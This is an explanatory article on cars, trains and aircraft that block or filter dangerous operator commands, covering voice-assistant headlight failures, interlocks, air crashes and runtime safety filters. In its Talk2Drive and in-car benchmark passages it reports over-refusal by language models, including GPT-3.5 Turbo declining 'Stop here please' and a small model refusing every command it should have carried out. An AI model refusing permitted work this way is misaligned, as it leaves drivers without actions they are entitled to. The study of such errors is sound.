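# Vehicles and aircraft that refuse dangerous commands

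## What it means for a vehicle to refuse a command

Many cars, aircraft, drones and trains have mechanisms that stop certain commands from taking effect. The controller of an automatic gearbox ignores a request for reverse at motorway speed, and the flight computers of many airliners keep the nose below the angle at which the wings would stall, however hard the pilot pulls. The operator is the person giving the commands, whether a driver, a pilot, a passenger, or a supervisor in a control room. Engineers say that a machine refuses a command when it does less than the operator asked, does something safer, or does nothing. They don't mean that the machine has a will.

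A crash in China shows what can happen when a car lacks a mechanism for refusing dangerous commands. On 25 February 2026, a Lynk & Co Z20, an electric crossover, was on an unlit highway in the dark when someone on board asked the voice assistant to turn off the reading light. The software took this as a request to turn off all the lights, including the headlights, according to City News Service's *China to Ban Futuristic Car Controls That Endanger Safety* (2026). The driver asked the assistant to turn the headlights back on, but it replied that the "operation could not be completed", and the car hit a guardrail, according to InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed*. Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese news service, reported no injuries.

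The incident is unusually well documented. Ismail (2026), in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*, reports both dashcam footage and an admission from the maker. Mu Jun, a Lynk & Co sales executive, apologised the next day and announced a software update that the company had already sent to its cars over the air. After the update, headlights "can only be turned off manually while the vehicle is in motion", as quoted in Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026).

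Owners of other cars soon tried the same thing. In tests collected by Internet Info Agency (2026), Zeekr models and a Deepal S05 switched off their headlights while moving when told to "turn off all lights". A Tesla prompted the driver to park first. Xiaomi's cars required the gear selector to be in Park, and XPeng's allowed the command only through a customised shortcut. Presumably all of these cars recognised the command but differed in what they required before carrying it out. Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) uses the term "safety gate" for software that checks the speed, the time of day and whether the car is moving before it allows a lights-off command.

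Opinions differ on whether the missing gate was a defect. Zhang Xiang, secretary-general of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association, told Global Times that the crash belonged to a stage in the development of smart cars and was not really a product-quality failure. Lei Wen, a lawyer whom Gasgoo interviewed, thought the owner could sue under the product-defect article of China's Civil Code if the mistaken switch-off and the lack of a physical emergency control amounted to a defect. Zhang's view is hard to reconcile with the owners' tests, since several competitors already had the gate. According to Gasgoo, other models of the same brand had it too.

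### The command and the person behind it

There are four levels of command. A control input, such as turning the wheel or pressing a pedal, moves the vehicle directly. A vehicle setting, such as turning on the headlights or locking a door, changes the vehicle's configuration. A manoeuvre, such as "stop here", leaves the control inputs to software, and a destination leaves the manoeuvres to software as well. Higher-level commands usually allow more time for checking, and they require the software to infer more of what the person meant.

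Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) show in *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* how far a system's guess can be from what the driver asked for. They ran Talk2Drive, an open-source system that transcribes a driver's speech, has a large language model (the kind of software behind chatbots) choose an action, and turns the choice into a script that can operate a vehicle. They spoke 30 commands into a laptop for each of four models. All four responded to "Please speed up", in a highway scenario, with a lane change to the left, which might suit only a driver stuck behind a lorry. In one run, the speech recogniser turned "Slow down and move to the right lane" into an empty string, and the system still output a change to the left lane.

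The Z20's error was only at the level of settings, but a driver travelling at speed on an unlit road needs headlights to see where to steer.

Who gives a command matters for some commands and hardly at all for others. *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 202 in-car voice commands. Each is listed with the speaker (driver, passenger, child or unknown), whether the car has authenticated that speaker, and the state of the vehicle. If a passenger says "Unlock all doors" in a parked car, the car should ask for confirmation. If a driver says "Turn off lane assist" at highway speed, the car should require the driver to do it by hand. In the Z20 case, Gasgoo reports that a passenger gave the command, while most other reports say it was the driver, but the lamps would have gone off either way. A driverless vehicle may also take instructions from a remote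 supervisor, and German law requires it to refuse a proposed manoeuvre that would endanger people.

How much a person's command counts also depends on who is driving. The engineering society SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, and *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) notes that China's national levels are broadly similar. Up to Level 2 the human is the driver, even while the car steers and brakes for minutes at a time, so a vehicle that refuses a command is refusing the person in charge of it. From Level 3 upwards the driver is an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while active. At Level 3 a person must be ready to take over when the system asks. A Level 4 system works only in certain places or conditions but must be able to bring the vehicle to a safe state without human help, and Level 5 removes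 those limits on where it works. While an ADS is active, people on board mostly give it destinations and requests, and a refusal is closer to a taxi driver declining to stop on a bend.

### Why the command would do harm

In an error, the operator means the command but has misjudged the situation, like a driver who selects reverse without noticing that the car is still rolling forward. In a misunderstanding, the operator wants something harmless but the machine does something else, as happened in the Z20. Malice is rarer and harder to deal with. An example is the co-pilot who deliberately flew a Germanwings airliner into a mountainside in 2015. In a forgery, the command does not come from the operator. Afroze and colleagues include suspected replays in their benchmark, which are recordings of a voice passed off as live speech.

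Each cause has its own remedy. Clearer displays reduce error, and better language software reduces misunderstanding. Authentication catches forged commands but doesn't stop a malicious operator with valid credentials, such as the Germanwings co-pilot. A rule based on the vehicle's state works without identifying the cause. Switching off the headlights at 100 km/h on an unlit road is dangerous whether the driver made a mistake, the voice assistant misheard or someone played a recording, and a block based only on speed and darkness covers all three cases. However, it would also stop a police officer with a good reason to drive without lights.

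### From a warning to a safe mode

A machine that detects a dangerous command has more options than yes and no.

| Response | What becomes of the command | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | It takes effect, with a message or alarm | A sign on the dashboard that the headlamps are off at night |
| Resist | It takes effect after extra effort or confirmation | A switch that needs two separate actions |
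| Limit | It takes effect up to a set value | A limiter that caps speed however far the pedal goes down |
| Block | Nothing happens | Xiaomi's lights-off voice command outside Park |
| Replace | The machine does something safer | A driverless car that stops when it cannot safely go on |

Afroze and colleagues distinguish three responses to a voice command that fall between obeying and refusing. The assistant can ask what the speaker meant, ask for confirmation, or leave the driver to perform the action with a physical control. Lynk & Co chose the third.

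Years before the crash, regulators had argued over whether a car should block a driver's command to turn off the headlamps or only warn the driver. In 2017 a task force was revising UN Regulation No. 48, which governs the lamps on road vehicles. A draft from Italy and SAE, GlobalAutoRegs' *Headlamp Switching Task Force working draft* (2017), would have let automatic switching-on in the dark override the driver's switch. The carmakers' international association, OICA, responded that July with its own wording. According to GlobalAutoRegs' (2017) summary, the driver could still turn the headlamps off but would get a clear message when night conditions set in.

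The later text combines elements of both. Paul-Henri Matha quotes it in the trade publication Driving Vision News, in the version that became mandatory for new vehicle types in January 2023 and will cover all types from September 2027. In the dark, the low beam comes on automatically. While the vehicle is moving, the driver can switch it off only with at least two deliberate actions, and certain other lamps, including the rear lights, must then be on. The driver may switch those lamps off as well only at 15 km/h or less, and the car must then give a visual warning, plus a sound or a vibration, for as long as they stay off.

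Under this rule, the low beam has a soft limit, which warns or resists but gives way if the operator insists. Above 15 km/h, the rear lights have a hard limit, which no normal control input can override. Lynk & Co's fix does not put a hard limit on the headlights, because it only stops voice commands from turning them off. A driver can still turn them off by hand while driving.

Regulation No. 48 also requires that the driver can always switch the low beam on by hand. The vehicle must always obey this command because it makes driving safer, but it resists the command to switch the lights off. The Z20's voice system did the opposite, switching the lights off on command and then failing to switch them back on. Some owners told Gasgoo they knew they could get around the fault by pulling and holding the high-beam lever, but a driver who is suddenly in the dark has little time to think of that.

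A false refusal occurs when a vehicle blocks or replaces a command that was safe or necessary. In the Talk2Drive trials, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered the instruction "Stop here please", given in an intersection scenario, with "Sorry, I cannot assist with that request." That model is old, though it is the software's default, and the three newer models all chose to stop. The opposite error, letting a dangerous command through, is easy to eliminate if false refusals are ignored, so a count of dangerous commands stopped is of little use without a count of false refusals. When Afroze and colleagues gave a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, only general advice about vehicle safety, it wrongly executed none of the 161 commands that called for some other response, but it also refused all 41 that it should have carried out. With detailed rules, it wrongly executed 6 of the 161 and refused 17 of the 41.

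### What "hardcoded" means

In older cars, the headlight switch closed a circuit. In the newer designs that Gasgoo describes, a central computer controls the lamps, and the voice system is one of its inputs. The Z20 has this kind of architecture, and Internet Info Agency (2026) reported that it had not adequately isolated the permissions for safety-critical functions. As a result, any input that could turn off the reading light could, in effect, also turn off the headlights.

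A hardcoded rule is a fixed rule that engineers keep separate from the software that plans or converses. A headlight rule, for example, might discard any lights-off request from the voice system while the car is moving in the dark. The rule relies on the speed and light sensors and ignores the conversation, so no phrasing, accent or argument changes the result. It matters where engineers place the rule. Zeekr's customer support said that drivers could switch off the headlights by voice only in Park, yet "turn off all lights" worked on the road. Ismail describes the same pattern across several models, which blocked most commands that named the headlights but let some vaguer ones through. The makers seem to have attached the block to particular requests, whereas a rule attached to the lamps would have caught both kinds.

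Written instructions to a language model do not provide this separation. Feakins and colleagues observe that many guardrails amount to telling a model in plain text how it should behave, which some researchers have likened to a fox guarding the henhouse. The software that may misread the request also has to apply the rule. In the benchmark by Afroze and colleagues, the three strongest models, GPT-4o and two versions of Gemini, made the right decision in 83 to 89 per cent of cases, but each still executed two or three of the 161 commands that it should not have executed. The scenarios are synthetic and assume a perfect transcript and a correctly identified speaker, so the results do not predict accidents on the road. But a fleet of cars handles so many commands that even rare errors could matter, and Afroze and colleagues conclude that independent checks on permissions and vehicle state must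 stand between the model and any vehicle function.

Better models will presumably make fewer such mistakes, but keeping the rule separate from the model lets people check the rule. A rule with three inputs has few enough combinations of speed, gear and light for an engineer to test them all, whereas nobody can list every sentence a driver might say. The maker can also replace the conversational software without retesting the rule's logic. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) applies this separation to a simulated in-car assistant. A language model only proposes actions, and a deterministic checker reviews each draft, returns its findings and checks the revision before any action goes ahead.

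Speed is another reason. In the Talk2Drive trials, the average time from speech to action was 1.8 seconds with the fastest model and 3.7 seconds with Claude Opus 4.5. A car at 100 km/h travels about 50 metres in 1.8 seconds and about 100 metres in 3.7. Gemini 3 Flash Preview once took 103 seconds. Comparing a few sensor values takes a negligible fraction of any of these times.

A hardcoded rule covers only the hazards that someone thought of in advance, and it works only as well as its sensors. It can also be removed. Lynk & Co added its rule by remote update within about a day, and another update could undo it. China's government intends to take part of that choice away from manufacturers. In March 2026, City News Service reported on planned standards for voice control of headlights, braking and steering. A spoken command to deactivate one of these in a moving car would either have no automatic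 effect or need a second confirmation plus a physical action, such as pressing a button. The button option assumes that the car has a suitable physical control. Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026) describes a separate draft that would require dedicated physical controls for functions such as turn signals, wipers and gear selection.

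## Interlocks: blocking a command in the wrong state

An interlock is the simplest kind of refusal. It blocks a command while a certain condition holds. Lynk & Co's headlight update works this way, as do the alcohol interlocks that keep an engine from starting until the driver passes a breath test. Most problems with interlocks come from how the machine detects the condition.

### Levers that lock one another

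In the early decades of railways, a signalman could clear two trains onto the same piece of track. In 1856, the English engineer John Saxby patented an apparatus that linked the signals to the points, the movable rails that send a train one way or the other. Later designs made the levers in the signal box lock one another, and in 1889 Parliament made interlocking compulsory on British passenger lines.

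In a simple example, a main line and a branch merge into one track at a junction. Lever 1 clears the signal for main-line trains, lever 2 clears the signal for branch trains, and lever 3 moves the points. At rest, both signals show danger and the points are set for the main line.

1. A main-line train approaches and the signalman pulls lever 1. The lever slides a metal bar inside the frame, and a wedge on the bar drops into a notch that holds lever 3 still.
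2. A branch train arrives, and he tries lever 2. It will not budge, because another wedge holds it until lever 3 has moved across.
3. The main-line train clears the junction. He puts lever 1 back, which returns the signal to danger and frees lever 3.
4. He pulls lever 3. The points swing towards the branch, lever 1 locks, and lever 2 comes free.

Three two-position levers have eight possible combinations. This frame allows four of them, and none of those four gives both trains a clear signal. An inspector could try all eight in a few minutes to check this.

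The frame responds only to its levers, though, so a signalman who put lever 1 back too early could still move the points under a passing train. Engineers prevented this with bars beside the rail that the train's wheels held down, and from the 1870s with track circuits, in which a weak current runs through the rails until a train's axles short it out. A broken rail or a flat battery also cuts off the current to the detector, so the signal protecting that stretch of track goes to danger. Such a false refusal usually does little harm, because a train can nearly always wait.

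Interlocking restrains the signalman, but a driver can still run past a red signal. Automatic train protection guards against this. In its fuller forms, a computer on the train receives the distance to the next stopping point and calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop there. Leaving out reaction time and safety margins, that speed is √(2*ad*), where *a* is the braking rate and *d* the distance left. A train that can slow by 0.7 metres per second every second may do about 135 km/h with a kilometre to go, 95 km/h at 500 metres and 67 km/h at 250. If the driver exceeds that speed, the computer first gives a warning and then applies the brakes.

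Britain chose a cheaper version, the Train Protection and Warning System, and had largely fitted it by the end of 2003. It checks trains only at certain places. Two transmitters lie between the rails on the approach to a signal, and a train that covers the gap between them too quickly brakes automatically. Another pair at the signal stops any train that passes it at red. The Rail Safety and Standards Board, the industry's safety body, estimated that the risk from trains passing red signals fell by roughly 90 per cent in the decade after 2001. The equipment doesn't account for the whole fall, because operators were also scrapping their weakest carriages and changing how they managed drivers.

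Signals fail, so drivers have a button that lets them pass a red one after the signaller has authorised it. They can also isolate the equipment. In March 2015 the crew of a steam-hauled charter train isolated it, ran through a red signal at Wootton Bassett and stopped across a junction that an express had crossed less than a minute earlier.

### How an aircraft detects the ground

Braking unnecessarily only makes a train late, but aircraft designers have no such harmless default, because the devices that stop an aircraft on a runway can destroy it in the air. Ground spoilers are panels on top of the wing that rise after touchdown and cut the lift, so that the aircraft's weight settles on the wheels and the brakes can grip. Thrust reversers redirect part of the engine's airflow forwards. When a reverser deployed without a command on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 climbing out of Bangkok in May 1991,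 the aircraft broke up and all 223 people on board died.

In some spoiler accidents, the pilot gave the command. In July 1970 the first officer of an Air Canada DC-8 pulled the spoiler lever about 60 feet above the runway at Toronto, apparently meaning only to arm the system for landing. The aircraft hit the runway, climbed away damaged and crashed, killing all 109 people on board. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) responded with a cockpit warning notice. It required locks only after another DC-8 crew did much the same thing at New York in 1973.

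To block these commands in flight, the aircraft needs to detect whether it is flying. Usually, sensors on the landing gear register whether the aircraft's weight has compressed the shock absorbers, and others measure how fast the wheels are turning. Both are indirect signs of whether the aircraft is flying. *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), by the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, sets out the conditions for the Airbus A320 of the time.

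| Device | Condition for it to work |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main legs, or wheels on both turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | Shock absorbers compressed on both main legs |
| Wheel brakes, normal mode | Wheels on both main legs turning at over 80 per cent of a computed reference speed |

It took a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress one shock absorber.

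### Lufthansa 2904

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 with 70 people on board approached Warsaw as a storm front crossed the airport. The tower had warned of windshear, a sudden change of wind, and the crew added speed, following their manual. The aircraft descended through the last 50 feet about 20 knots above the recommended speed. It also had a strong tailwind, although the tower had reported a partial headwind.

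The A320's right main wheels touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway. The pilot tried the brakes at once, but they did nothing, and he asked the other pilot to help. Nine seconds passed before the left landing gear took enough weight for the logic to register a landing, and by then the aircraft was 1,525 metres along the runway. The spoilers rose and the reversers opened, and about four seconds later the wheel brakes began to work. The aircraft left the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres further on. One of the pilots and one passenger died.

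This was a false refusal. The aircraft was on the ground and the crew asked for braking, but the logic withheld it because only one side had met the test. The design was also circular, because the spoilers put weight on the wheels, but the logic required weight on the wheels before it would raise the spoilers. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, reports that at 149 knots, about the speed when the nosewheel touched, the wings were still carrying some 49.5 tonnes and the wheels only 9.3. Wheel speed could also have triggered the spoilers, but the tyres were probably aquaplaning on standing water and never spun up.

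The crew could have bypassed part of the block by turning off the anti-skid switch, which would have let the brakes work in an alternate mode that did not depend on wheel speed. It seems unrealistic to expect anyone to think of that in nine seconds.

Leyman, an engineer with past connections to Airbus, recalculated the landing, removing one factor at a time. Without the delay caused by the logic, the aircraft would have stopped 2,745 metres from the start of the runway, with 85 metres to spare by his figures. Reducing only the speed at 50 feet, to the maximum in Lufthansa's manual, would have stopped it at 2,700 metres. Even a landing with the wings level would have produced a delay of about four seconds. Officially, the crew's decisions caused the accident, and the design features that limited the braking were an additional reason. Leyman saw no benefit in singling out one cause, which seems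 right, since removing any one of several would have been enough to stop the aircraft on the runway.

The episode shows that the interlock's test for "on the ground" was too strict for a fast landing on one wheel, not that the interlock should be removed. Leyman suggests a trigger of one main leg plus the nosewheel, as on the larger Airbus A330 and A340, and had heard informally that Airbus had since added logic to shed some of the lift at touchdown. A looser test makes it easier for the spoilers to deploy during a bounce, so designers have to weigh that risk against the risk that the spoilers stay locked after a real landing.

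### Air India 171

At Warsaw, the logic blocked a command that the crew needed. The Boeing 787 operating Air India Flight 171 acted on a signal that nobody in the cockpit seems to have wanted to take responsibility for. It took off from Ahmedabad for London on 12 June 2025 and crashed into a medical college within about half a minute, killing 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

Two fuel control switches, one per engine, sit below the thrust levers. Each has two positions, RUN and CUTOFF, and the pilot must lift the switch over a stop to move it. The stop guards against an accidental knock, but once a switch is at CUTOFF, the aircraft shuts off fuel to that engine at any height.

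The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2025) gives this sequence, from the flight recorder:

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:08:39 | Sensors change from ground to air |
| about 08:08:42 | Engine 1 switch goes to CUTOFF, engine 2 switch a second later |
| about 08:08:47 | Emergency turbine begins supplying hydraulic power |
| about 08:08:52 | Engine 1 switch returns to RUN |
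| 08:08:56 | Engine 2 switch returns to RUN |
| about 08:09:05 | A pilot transmits a mayday call |
| 08:09:11 | Recording stops |

Both engines relit. Engine 1 had begun to recover, while engine 2 was still losing speed. On the voice recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other answers that he did not. The bureau did not identify which pilot asked the question.

The dispute is mainly about what moved the switches, if anything did. A recorded change of position is not enough to tell whether a hand or a fault caused it. In 2018 the FAA had warned that some Boeing 737s had fuel switches with the locking feature disengaged, and the 787's switches have a similar design. The warning was advisory, and Air India had not done the suggested inspections. But the airline had replaced the module containing the switches in 2019 and 2023, for unrelated reasons, and had no report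 of a switch defect since.

In July 2026 a minister told parliament that investigators had so far found no defect in the locking mechanism, according to Xinhua's *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch* (2026). They were still examining the thrust control module, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). A sound lock makes it less likely that someone knocked a switch by accident, particularly two switches a second apart. It does not show whether anyone moved them deliberately, or rule out an electrical fault elsewhere. GE Aerospace, which made the engines, had already submitted its analysis of them, according to Free Press Journal's *Jet Engine Manufacturer GE Aerospace Submits AI-171 Engines' Analysis To AAIB*.

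Pilots and relatives have contested the inquiry in court. The Federation of Indian Pilots wants investigators to consider an American firm's findings (Jain, 2026, *Air India Crash*), and the captain's father has asked the Supreme Court for a separate independent investigation (Business Standard, 2026, *Investigation into deadly Air India crash in final stage, says govt*). The final report missed its October date, and on 18 November the government told the court that it needed two to three more weeks. There is no official cause until the report appears (James, 2026, *Air India 171 final report due in 2-3 weeks, court told*), so any description of the crash as a suicide, a slip or a software fault is still a guess.

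### Should an aircraft refuse to shut down both engines?

A milder version of this problem occurred in June 1987, when the captain of a Delta Boeing 767 climbing out of Los Angeles reached for the engine control switches and shut off the fuel to both engines by mistake. The crew restarted the engines about 500 feet above the sea, and the FAA ordered a guard between the fuel switches. A guard helps prevent a slip of the hand, but it does little to stop a deliberate act and nothing to stop a false electrical signal.

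An interlock could make the aircraft ignore a command to cut the second engine below, say, 1,000 feet. On the recorded facts, this would probably have saved Flight 171. The aircraft had passed the speed above which certification rules require a twin-engined airliner to be able to continue its take-off and climb away on one engine. But if the fault was in the wiring between the interlock and the fuel valves, the engine would have stopped anyway.

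The rule still lets a crew shut down one burning engine, which weakens the usual objection about fire. A crew that shuts down the wrong engine is a harder case. In February 2015, one engine of a TransAsia ATR 72 lost thrust soon after take-off from Taipei, the crew shut down the other, and 43 people died. A rule that only counted shutdown commands would have allowed this, since there was only one. A better rule would refuse to cut an engine that is giving thrust when no other engine is. It would have to treat an engine as lost as soon as its fuel stops, because at Ahmedabad the first engine was still spinning fast when the second switch moved.

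Restarts are harder to handle. Boeing's checklist for losing both engines tells the crew to move both fuel switches to CUTOFF and then back to RUN, which resets the engines for another start. A flat ban on shutting down both engines would block the crew's best chance of recovery. The thrust-based rule avoids this if both engines have clearly failed, but engines sometimes fail only partially. After US Airways Flight 1549 hit geese at under 3,000 feet over New York in 2009, one engine kept running, but with too little power to keep the aircraft up. Someone would have to choose the thrust below which a pilot may cut the fuel, much as Airbus chose 6,300 kg and 72 knots. The interlock should never block the command to return to RUN, which was the only command that could have helped the crew of Flight 171.

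After a crash landing, the crew must stop both engines before people evacuate past them, so a fuel interlock would have to stop applying at touchdown. But a crash can tear off the landing gear, as it did at Warsaw, and with it the sensors that detect a landing. An engine that the crew can't stop on the ground is dangerous. After an engine burst on Qantas Flight 32, an Airbus A380, in 2010, severed wiring left the crew unable to shut down another engine once they had landed at Singapore. It ran for hours beside leaking fuel until firefighters stopped it with foam. A fuel interlock should therefore allow the command if the sensors disagree or stop reporting, which is the reverse of the railway's practice.

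Boeing's cockpits already have a second way to cut off fuel, because each engine has a fire handle that also closes its fuel valves. A latch holds the handle until the fire detector trips, but the pilot can release the latch by hand. If an interlock blocked only the ordinary fuel switches, the crew could use the fire handles to get around most false refusals, with a delay of a few seconds.

A pilot who meant to crash could use the same handles. The case for the interlock is therefore fairly strong if the Indian investigators find a slip or a false signal from the switches, and much weaker if they find that someone cut the fuel on purpose. Even in the first case, a manufacturer would be adding a part that could fail on any flight to prevent an event that crews almost never face, and would have to show that the part won't leave a crew unable to stop an engine.

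## Safety filters: testing every command before it reaches the controls

A safety filter is software between the command and the controls that predicts what a command would lead to. It passes the command if the vehicle could still recover afterwards, and otherwise replaces it with a safer one. The braking curve in automatic train protection is a simple version. An interlock suits commands that are dangerous in one state and harmless in another, such as raising the spoilers, but steering, braking and accelerating are rarely so clear-cut. Whether a driver can safely press the accelerator depends on speed, distance and grip together, and blocking the pedal may not help, since the car would still roll towards an obstacle.

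The design treats whoever gives the commands as untrusted, whether that is a person or a planner, the software that chooses the vehicle's path. Many planners are now neural networks, whose behaviour engineers struggle to verify in advance. As with the hardcoded headlight rule, engineers need not verify the filter again when the commander changes, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021). In its *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), the standards body ASTM International treats even a licensed pilot as untrusted, because a pilot may on rare occasions be disoriented or incapacitated.

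### One command, from request to actuator

Besides the commander, the basic design has three parts. A backup controller is a simple program that can bring the vehicle to safety, for instance by braking fully. A monitor checks whether the backup would still work if the vehicle obeyed the latest command, and a switch connects either the commander or the backup to the controls.

Suppose a car that can brake at 6 m/s² is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 45 metres away. The filter runs 20 times a second, and the driver asks for a gentle acceleration of 1 m/s².

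1. The filter reads the speed and the distance and checks that they make sense. It rejects a distance that has changed by more than the speed could explain.
2. The monitor calculates where the car would be one cycle later if it obeyed. It would be 44.0 metres from the obstacle, at 20.05 m/s.
3. From that point the monitor simulates the backup. Full braking would stop the car in 33.5 metres, with 10.5 to spare.
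4. The simulated stop ends short of the obstacle, so the switch sends the driver's command to the motor. If it had not, the switch would have sent full braking.
5. A twentieth of a second later, the cycle starts again with new readings.

The filter passes only commands that leave the backup workable, so the backup is still available in the next cycle. This is why the monitor simulates a recovery instead of just checking that the car hasn't hit anything. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer avoid crashing.

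If the driver holds 20 m/s, the car loses a metre of margin in each cycle. The filter passes eleven commands and rejects the twelfth, so the driver notices nothing for just over half a second, and then the car brakes as hard as it can.

### Simplex

This all-or-nothing design is called the Simplex architecture. It dates from the 1990s, and *S3A* (2012) describes it as "using simplicity to control complexity". Engineers have applied it to remote-controlled cars, pacemakers and avionics. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that only the backup and the decision module (the monitor and its switching logic) need certification in advance, so the main controller can be as complex as its designers want.

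Simplex guarantees that a vehicle that starts in a recoverable state stays in one, whatever the commander does. The guarantee assumes that the backup works as verified, that the monitor's model of the vehicle is accurate, and that the backup and monitor both run in every cycle. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a fault in the operating system could crash either of them, which would void the guarantee. One remedy, which *S3A* describes, is to put the backup and the decision module on a separate chip from the main controller.

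Verifying the backup is the hard part, because the controllers that perform best are often the hardest to analyse. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced advance verification with a check during operation. The backup generates a complete path to safety, and a checker tests it before the vehicle relies on it. If a new path fails, the vehicle still has the last one that passed. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlling groups of simulated F-16s sometimes produced unsafe commands, but the checks prevented collisions.

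If the filter returns control as soon as the danger passes, a commander who keeps making the same request can make control switch rapidly between the normal controller and the backup, which wears out actuators and unsettles passengers. A latched filter avoids this by keeping the backup in charge until a further condition is met, such as the vehicle reaching a particular position or a person approving the return.

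Autoware, an open-source driving system, has a related switch. Its *Fail-safe* documentation describes a "command selector" that normally passes on the planner's output but changes to a routine that stops the car when the software detects a fault. By default, a comfortable stop can become an emergency stop, but not the reverse. Nvidia lists a "policy and safety evaluator" beside the neural network in its driving software, according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles*.

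### Run-time assurance

Aviation authorities usually approve software based on evidence of how it was written and tested. A neural network or an off-the-shelf component often has no such evidence. ASTM standard F3269, first published in 2017 and mainly for unmanned aircraft, offers an alternative called run-time assurance. The maker shows that trusted parts will keep the aircraft safe even if the untrusted part goes wrong.

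The standard adds an input manager to the three parts of Simplex, to screen sensor data before the monitor or the backup uses it. The designer sets an inner threshold that triggers the backup and an outer limit that the aircraft must never cross. In an uneventful flight, the aircraft stays inside the threshold. If it crosses the threshold, the backup may bring it back inside and return control, or may hold it safely between the threshold and the outer limit. If it crosses the outer limit, the system has failed.

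F3269 lists what a maker must show, so complying with it does not prove that an aircraft is safe. The designer must work out the conditions in which the monitor can detect trouble and those in which the backup can deal with it. The aircraft may rely on the system only in conditions where both are possible. The designer must also account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. The standard leaves the acceptable rate of false alarms to each aircraft's specification, and warns designers against using run-time assurance to make up for a poorly designed main function.

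Makers benefit most after approval, when the 2021 revision is meant to let them upgrade the untrusted function with few changes to the certification. This matters a good deal for neural networks that developers retrain often.

### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function makes it possible to brake lightly early on, which a driver would probably prefer to a sudden emergency stop. It is a formula for the safety margin, combined with a rule about how fast the margin may shrink.

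For the car above, the margin is the distance to the obstacle minus the distance needed to stop:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*)

With *d* = 45 metres, *v* = 20 m/s and *b* = 6 m/s², the car needs 33.3 metres to stop, so *h* is 11.7 metres. The rate at which *h* changes, d*h*/d*t*, must be at least −*αh*, so the smaller the margin gets, the more slowly it is allowed to shrink.

To turn this into a limit on the pedal, let *u* be the car's acceleration, negative when it brakes. The distance falls by *v* metres every second and the stopping distance grows by *vu*/*b*, so the margin changes at a rate of −*v* − *vu*/*b*. Putting this into the rule and rearranging gives

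*u* ≤ *b*(*αh*/*v* − 1)

The filter applies the acceleration closest to the driver's request within this limit. If *α* is 1 per second, the limit is −2.5 m/s², so the car brakes moderately even if the driver wants to speed up. If *α* is 2, the limit is +1 m/s², and the filter passes the driver's gentle acceleration unchanged.

| *α* (per second) | Distance at which braking starts, at a steady 20 m/s | Limit on acceleration at 45 m |
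|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73 m | −4.25 m/s² |
| 1 | 53 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 2 | 43 m | +1 m/s² |
| 4 | 38 m | +8 m/s², more than most cars can manage |

The parameter *α* determines how early the filter takes over. As *α* grows, the point where it intervenes approaches 33 metres, the last place from which full braking works, and the filter behaves increasingly like Simplex. Designers must choose *α* by judgement, because a low value annoys drivers who had the situation under control and a high one leaves little room for error.

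Even a short delay can use up most of the margin. If the distance reading is half a second old, a car at 20 m/s has already covered 10 of its 11.7 metres of margin. With *α* at 2, the driver could also have been accelerating at 1 m/s² during that half second, which would put the car about 15 centimetres past the last point at which it could have stopped. Designers can subtract the expected delay from the margin, but the car then brakes earlier on every approach. The filter's own calculations need not add much delay. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle*, report a time of about 3 milliseconds for a filter on a car, during which a car at 20 m/s moves 6 centimetres.

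Dallas and colleagues also set out the theorem behind the method. A vehicle that starts safe stays safe if every safe state has at least one available command that satisfies the rule, and the controller always chooses such a command. The braking example meets the first condition because full braking satisfies the rule whenever *h* is zero or more. Finding a formula for *h* that meets this condition is much harder for a car that also steers and whose tyres can slide.

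Simulation results suggest that a safety filter can prevent collisions even when the planner is unreliable. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tests a deliberately undertrained planner in four traffic scenarios. The planner averaged between 7 and 29 collisions per scenario without a filter and none with one.

But the rule considers only the present instant, so a car can satisfy it on a straight road and still enter a bend too fast. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) tested several kinds of filter on simulated cars that followed unsafe learned planners. Only the filters that checked a whole backup manoeuvre, as Simplex does, avoided every collision. Filters that checked a single step still allowed collisions, even with a more exact description of the cars' shapes.

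A filter that looks further ahead may also interfere less overall. *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026) describes a filter that sometimes corrects a safe command to avoid a larger correction later. In a simulated collision-avoidance task, it cut total correction by about half across 100 starting positions. A driver may still object to being corrected before the danger is apparent.

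### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

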